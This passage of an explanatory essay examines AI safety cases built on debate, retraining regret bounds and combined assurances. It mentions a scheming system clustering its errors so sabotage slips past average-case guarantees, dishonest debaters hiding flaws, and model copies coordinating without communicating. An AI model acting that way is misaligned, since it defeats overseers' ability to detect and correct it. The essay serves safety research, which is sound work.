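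The second claim needs a theorem about the rules of debate. In older versions, a dishonest debater could present a false argument whose flaw neither side could find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduced the rules that Buhl and colleagues were relying on to prevent this, but those rules guarantee correct answers only on average over questions. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found rules that work for every question in the same class.

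Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and the first debater says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so the debater has misrepresented at least a sixth of all the studies. If the second debater picks a study at random from the supposed two thirds, there is at least a 1 in 4 chance that it was misrepresented. If the first debater had instead said that 50 of 99 studies supported the claim, a single error could have reversed the result, and the second debater could have won by showing that the argument was too sensitive to errors.

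With five levels of such arguments, a challenger finds a lie in at least one of every 1,024 debates on average, so a few thousand debates will almost certainly reveal it. Checking 99 studies at each level would take about 9.5 billion judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do fundamentally better if they use human judgments only as answers to questions. But the result assumes those judgments are right and that training has taught the second debater to play this way.

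### Why single errors have to be tolerable

Learning theory enters the safety case through the third claim. If the developers keep judging the system's work by debate and retrain it every k decisions, Buhl and colleagues suggest that its regret could grow at most like

ρk√T + ρε′T,

where T is the number of decisions and ρ is the most that one decision can cost. The first term is the cost of adapting to new conditions. The second comes from errors that debate fails to correct.

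Suppose ρ is 1, k is 10 and ε′ is 0.01, and ignore unspecified constants. After a million decisions, each term is 10,000. After 100 million, the first term is 100,000 and the second is a million. More frequent retraining lowers only the first term, so in the long run the system can still lose 0.01 per decision. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a later research agenda, notes that this is only an average-case bound, so individual errors can still occur.

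The fourth claim therefore has to show that sabotage would take many bad actions. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and an error rate of one in a thousand, and sabotage takes five errors. If errors are independent, only about 0.4 percent of runs contain five or more. But the same average rate is possible if a fifth of the runs contain five errors each and the rest contain none. A scheming system would have reason to group its errors this way.

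Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does as much harm as possible, and rely on the resets to prevent errors from building up between runs. They acknowledge that copies of the same model, which reason alike, might still coordinate without communicating. Even honest debaters can disclose information they shouldn't, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out.

If one wrong action could cause a disaster, the third and fourth claims both fail, because retraining would come too late. In its agenda, AISI suggests applying the same kind of training to proposed actions before the system carries any of them out, and letting the system decline uncertain cases. AISI lists both as open problems, and Buhl and colleagues say that even their low-stakes argument isn't strong with current techniques.

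*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally for justifying systems after developers have built them. In established safety-critical industries, a safety case guides the design from the start. For the debate system, that would mean choosing its tasks and the limits on its access before training, so that the fourth claim didn't depend on a setting chosen later.

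### Two assurances of 99 percent

Buhl and colleagues hope that several independent arguments could make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. How much this helps depends on whether all the arguments have to be right or one is enough.

Suppose two assurances each have a 99 percent chance of holding. If safety requires both, as when a proof depends on a world model, we can add their chances of failure, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 2 percent. In the same way, if each of the debate argument's four claims has a 99 percent chance of holding, the whole argument has at least a 96 percent chance. This works even if the failures are related, but adding can only make the combined assurance weaker than its parts.

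If either assurance is enough to prevent harm, we have to multiply:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

If two assurances each have a 0.01 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If the second fails half the time when the first does, the chance is one in 200. If they always fail together, it is one in 100, the same as with the first assurance alone.

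Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, later work from AISI, explain why this matters for AI systems that do safety research. Ten papers might each give evidence that a new model is safe, but share an unexamined assumption. If each paper had a 10 percent chance of being wrong and their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if the shared assumption has a 5 percent chance of being false, and all the papers fail without it, that chance is at least 5 percent. Papers written by copies of one model are especially likely to share mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing debate methods don't have a good way to combine evidence that may share mistakes.

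Testing for independence takes many cases. By the rule of three, engineers need about 300 failures of the first assurance to show that the second fails at most 1 percent of the time when the first has failed. If the first fails once in 100 cases, collecting those failures takes about 30,000 cases, as many as testing the combined figure of one in 10,000 directly. Engineers can save time by making the first assurance fail on purpose, but the failures they cause may differ from those that happen in use.

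The case for multiplying therefore depends mainly on knowing why each assurance might fail. Protections that look separate can fail for the same reason. Suppose a verifier that blocks unsafe doses and an estimate based on a network's weights both use the same world model. If that model omits a lethal drug interaction, the verifier will approve the combination and the estimate will count it as harmless.
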